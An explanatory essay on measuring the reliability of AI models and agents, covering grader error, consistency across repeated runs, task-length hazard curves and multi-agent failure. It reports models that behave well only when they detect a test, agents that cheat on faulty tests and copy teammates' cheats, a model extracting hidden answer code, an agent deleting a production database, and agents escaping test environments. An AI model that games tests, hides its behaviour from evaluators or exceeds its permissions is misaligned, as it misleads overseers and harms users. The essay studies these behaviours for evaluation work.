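Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000. The measured failure rate would be about 0.1%, roughly 1,000 times the true rate, and only about one in 1,000 flagged answers would be a real failure. If the true failure rate were 10%, the same grader would measure about 10.1%, and about 99% of flagged answers would be real failures.

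In a test with 100,000 answers, people could check the 100 or so that the grader flags. Failures that the grader misses are harder to correct because nobody reads the unflagged answers. If the grader misses half of all failures, the measured rate is half the true rate, even if people review the flagged answers perfectly. Angell and colleagues list the grader as a possible source of error and warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harm that a grader can't detect.

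Importance sampling doesn't correct for a grader's false alarms, since it estimates how often the grader would flag an answer. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms are rarer than one in a million, the grader would have to check about three million acceptable answers without flagging any. Wu and Hilton point out that a failure could be defined as whatever a particular grader flags. This gives the probability a precise meaning, but how often the grader flags answers may differ from how often answers harm users.

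The fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used need no grader, but they leave out every other way of giving the same information. Their keyword check covers more answers, but it would count a refusal that mentions the keyword as a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, although recognising one doesn't mean that it will. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed leading models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best models told the two apart far better than chance, though less well than people did.

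Suppose a model fails on one request in a million, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of the test requests and never misclassifies a real request as a test, the measured failure probability will be one in ten million. If it detects all of them, no number of tests will reveal the failures. The tail line would also fail, because it would be based on the low probabilities measured in tests.

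Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme version, in which a model looks for signs that it is still in training and behaves well only until it is in use. They suggest drawing test requests from a distribution broad enough to give every possible real request at least a tiny probability. A tester would estimate how often the model does something catastrophic under that distribution. This remains a proposal. It would need a method that works at extremely low probabilities and a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

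For now, it is more practical to test on requests from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in service. Real requests contain fewer signs of a test and are more likely to include rare kinds that an invented test set lacks. They also shorten the extrapolation. A forecast for 100 million requests extends the line by a factor of 100 if it starts from a million recorded requests, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested, but by a factor of 100,000 if it starts from 1,000.

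## AI agents: repeated runs, long tasks and failures that spread

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it marks the task as finished. Each step is another chance to fail, and some failures are irreversible. For example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Testers usually count an agent's failures per task, but tasks range from a minute's work to several days' work.

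### Five runs of the same task

Benchmarks for agents usually report the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt, which doesn't show whether it would solve them again. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran every task five times. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks:

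- GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds.
- τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

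Where possible, the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable token. Outcomes still varied between runs, partly because rounding errors in the computation depend on how busy the servers are.

Let $p_t$ be the share of runs in which the agent solves task $t$, and $T$ the number of tasks. The measure of outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2 .$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents with the same average success can therefore get very different scores:

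| Agent | Success in one run | Consistency | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the others | 80% | 1 | 80% |

Users of the consistent agent can learn which tasks not to give it. The inconsistent agent is better if someone can easily recognise a correct result, because at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.97% of the time. But retrying doesn't help if a failed attempt has already refunded the wrong customer.

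With only five runs per task, the measured score tends to be too high, because chance makes the agent's results on some tasks look more consistent than they are. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, much as the classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust.

### What the agents coped with

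Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, so agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation varied widely on GAIA.

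To test robustness, they compared each agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions with its ordinary accuracy. Most agents kept nearly all of their accuracy when the team renamed data fields and changed date formats. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more. The team had another model rewrite each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and several agents did much worse on the reworded GAIA questions. An agent that misreads a research question may search for the wrong thing from the start, while a customer service agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from.

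Most agents also coped well with injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, which affected each tool call with a probability of 0.2. However, the test may have been much easier than this figure suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the test program retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. An error would then reach the agent in only

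$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

of calls. If the experiments ran this way, the high scores show little about how agents handle frequent faults.

After each task, the agents rated their confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Newer models, Claude models in particular, gave ratings closer to their actual success rates. But an agent that solves 70% of its tasks can match its success rate by answering "70" every time, which doesn't help a user decide which results to check. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at rating their successes higher than their failures. On τ-bench they were somewhat better, but most models' ratings still barely distinguished correct results from incorrect ones.

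The team also had a language model check the records of each run for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The test is far too small to show that serious violations are rare. Even if none occurred in the 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks), the 3/n rule would only show that the violation rate is below about 2.3%, assuming the runs are independent. If all five runs of a task tend to go the same way, there are effectively 26 runs and the bound rises to about 11%.

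### Did reliability improve in two years?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. This conclusion depends partly on their overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The score excludes rule violations, which clearly improved, because an average would hide rare disasters. Robustness to tool faults and altered formats makes up two-ninths of the score, and most agents were already near the maximum on both. Another two-ninths depends on how similar an agent's steps and resource use are from run to run, though many users wouldn't mind if these varied. The low outcome consistency doesn't depend on these weights, and it matters more to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

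Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from capability. They accept that a perfect agent would make separate measures redundant, since an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Until agents are perfect, one may fail on a known set of tasks while another with the same accuracy fails unpredictably.

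Outcome consistency adds little to accuracy when an agent almost always succeeds. An agent with average success $a$ has a consistency score of at least $(2a-1)^2$. At 50% success the score can be anything from 0 to 1, but at 99% it is at least 0.96. Measuring rule violations, however, adds information even when accuracy is perfect. τ-bench judges success by the final state of the database, so an agent could change the right bookings without ever checking a customer's identity and still have an accuracy of 100%.

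### A half-life for agents

The tasks in τ-bench are short. For longer ones, most of the evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task by the time that a human expert needs for it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results: an agent has a constant hazard rate, so it is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work. This would happen if a long task consisted of many similar steps and one failed step ruined the whole task. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then

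$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T} .$$

$T$ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that solves half of all eight-hour tasks would solve a quarter of 16-hour tasks. To find the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, set $S(t) = 0.99$:

$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.0145\,T ,$$

or about seven minutes. An agent that can do a day's work half the time would therefore be dependable, in this modest sense, only for very small jobs.

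Hamilton (2026) tested this with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or for products whose defects show up early:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k} .$$

The hazard rate is constant if $k = 1$, rises during the task if $k > 1$ and falls if $k < 1$. In METR's data, $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

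The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. The table compares three curves for an agent that solves half of all eight-hour tasks. The log-logistic curve is the type that METR uses, here with a slope that matches the Weibull curve at the 50% point:

| Curve | Length for 80% success | Length for 99% success | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 hours 35 minutes | 7 minutes | 25% |
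| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 73 minutes | 25 seconds | 35% |
| Log-logistic | 91 minutes | 2 minutes | 36% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fitted the data about equally well. For the curves fitted to real models, Ord reports that the task lengths at which the two curves predict 99% success differ by a factor of 20, and he calls such estimates deeply uncertain. A direct test would avoid the curves, but by the 3/n rule, showing 99% success at one task length with 95% confidence takes 300 independent tasks of that length without a failure. METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to over 20 hours.

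Failures on very easy tasks also affect the curves. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in March. With a constant hazard rate, its 80% horizon would be almost four hours, but METR's curve gave about 70 minutes. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. A constant hazard rate would then give an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, much closer to the one from METR's curve. Much of the evidence against Ord's original model, at least for Opus 4.6, comes from occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial for it.

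### Falling hazard or a mixture of tasks?

Even a curve that fits perfectly wouldn't show that the hazard rate falls during a task. Suppose that an agent fails on average twice an hour in half of all tasks and once in 20 hours in the others, and that neither rate changes during a task. It would fail on 46% of one-hour tasks. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks would cut its success rate by only another 15%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on tasks with the lower failure rate. The hazard rate would appear to fall when all tasks are pooled, even though it is constant within each one.

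In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that any Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 can come from tasks with constant hazard rates that differ from task to task, or even from tasks whose hazard rates rise. Success rates at different task lengths therefore can't show that an agent's hazard rate falls during a task.

Repeated runs provide the missing information. If the hazard rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once on an equally difficult two-hour task. More generally, the probability that two independent runs both succeed is

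$$S_2(t) = S\big(2^{1/k}\,t\big),$$

where $k$ now describes the hazard within a task. Suppose an agent succeeds in both runs on 60% of one-hour tasks, and in a single run on 60% of 90-minute tasks. Then $2^{1/k} = 1.5$ and $k$ is about 1.7, so the hazard rate rises.

Zhao applied this to METR's records of tens of thousands of runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. In the older data, the evidence suggested a rising rate for all five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5. The newer data are less clear, and the result was inconclusive for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

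The method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, apart from length, and that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one. A rising hazard rate may mean that errors accumulate, or only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task to find out which explanation is right.

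The large differences between tasks may matter more to users. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, between 90 minutes and three hours long, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. If it solves the varying tasks half the time, its chance of five successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is about 34%. Ord's original formula, applied to each task, implies a 50% chance of success at this length, which would make the chance of five in a row 3%.

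### Passing by cheating

A task's score also depends on whether the tester counts cheating as a failure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon varied enormously with the treatment of these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
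|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capability. A measure of reliability has to count cheating as a failure, because cheating breaks a stated requirement even if the program passes the test.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit a correct program or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned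 the wrong answer.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In some experiments the agents could open a record of their teammates' work. The same model cheated at very different rates:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Record shows only honest work by teammates | 4% |
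| Record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer has judged | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so nearly all the agents in the last row saw a cheat marked as rejected. About a third of them still cheated. A reviewer can keep bad code out of the product without stopping other agents from copying the method. Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, and the record shows them a working way to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating.

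Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%, but they worked much less well once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record. After that, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, with or without warnings.

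### One model, many cheating rates

A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna could therefore report almost any cheating rate from 0% to 94%, depending on the problem and on what the agents could see. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often models cheat. An average over a tester's scenarios has the same weakness as the average over corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Suppose that one task in 100 has a faulty test. In 90% of these cases the agent works alone, and in 10% it sees an accepted cheat. With Vaid's figures, it would cheat on

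$$0.01 \times (0.9 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 94\%) \approx 0.16\%$$

of all tasks. The shared record would account for 60% of the cheating although it is present in only a tenth of the cases with faulty tests. A test of single agents would miss this.

Comparisons between models can also change with the scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 84 runs used only 14 problems, so the upper bound on Opus 5.5's cheating rate is between 3.6% and about 19%, depending on how similar the runs of each problem are.

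### Why agents' failure rates don't multiply

A company might have two agents solve each problem and accept the result only if both reach the same answer. If each cheats on 7% of problems with a faulty test, and they do so independently, both cheat on about 0.5%. The correct formula for two agents $A$ and $B$ is

$$P(\text{both cheat}) = P(A \text{ cheats}) \times P(B \text{ cheats} \mid A \text{ cheats}) .$$

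If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat, the last factor rises from 7% to 94% and both agents cheat on about 6.6% of problems, so the second agent provides almost no protection.

Hiding the first agent's work would help, but it wouldn't make the two agents independent. Both meet the same faulty test, much as separately written flight programs failed together because some inputs were hard for all of them. The agents may also be copies of the same model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and conclude that engineers can't simply multiply the reliabilities of the components. In some of the hierarchies tested in those experiments, passing a task down through more agents also led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more tasks.

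Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Correcting the record later is less effective. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating only from 96% to 68%.

### A reliability programme for agents

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet fit agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so testers may disagree about what counts as a failure. It may also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and its environment keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their scores as a practical starting point until researchers can define failures and conditions of use more formally.

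Pan and colleagues think that the established methods are still a usable foundation if engineers adapt them. In their programme, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and evidence for the exact system in use. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because, although nobody can list everything that a general-purpose agent may encounter, a company that uses an agent only to process refunds can restrict its tools and record its requests.

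The definition of failure should include unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy and unsafe use of tools. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it by unsound reasoning. If the agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a person for help, they count that as a success. This encourages caution, but an agent that always asked for help would never fail, so a company also needs to record how often the agent finishes the work.

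Pan and colleagues sort the causes of failure into four levels, and one incident can involve all of them. In security tests, for example, some agents have escaped from the test environment and affected real systems. The environment had a route to the outside (a technical component), the agent carried on beyond its limits (its loop of actions), it took unauthorised actions (its conduct), and the people running the test supervised it too weakly (governance). Pan and colleagues recommend controlling the agent's conduct with written operating rules, like those for a junior employee, and enforcing them through permissions that the agent can't change.

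To calculate a failure rate from incidents, a company must also record exposure, such as the number of tasks, hours of work or tool calls. Without it, engineers can learn about causes from ten reported database deletions but can't tell how often agents delete databases. As with Waymo's updates, a company would soon notice if an update doubled the rate of common failures, but not if it doubled the rate of very rare ones. Agents that copy one another also fail in clusters, so their failure counts need wider margins of error, as do counts of disengagements in Waymo's cars.

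The programme treats every change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the workflow as a repair, including any change that an agent makes to itself and keeps. Engineers must document each change and retest the parts it affects. This rule is less strict than the one in the UK nuclear industry, where a changed program counts as new, and it relies on knowing which parts a change affects.

It can be very hard to tell whether a change to an agent's instructions will affect its behavior. In Vaid's experiments, adding one sentence about how the system accepts code raised the share of agents that cheated from 6% to 44%, even though the sentence didn't mention cheating and the rule against cheating stayed in place. A company that edits its agent's instructions every week may therefore have to rerun all its tests after each edit.
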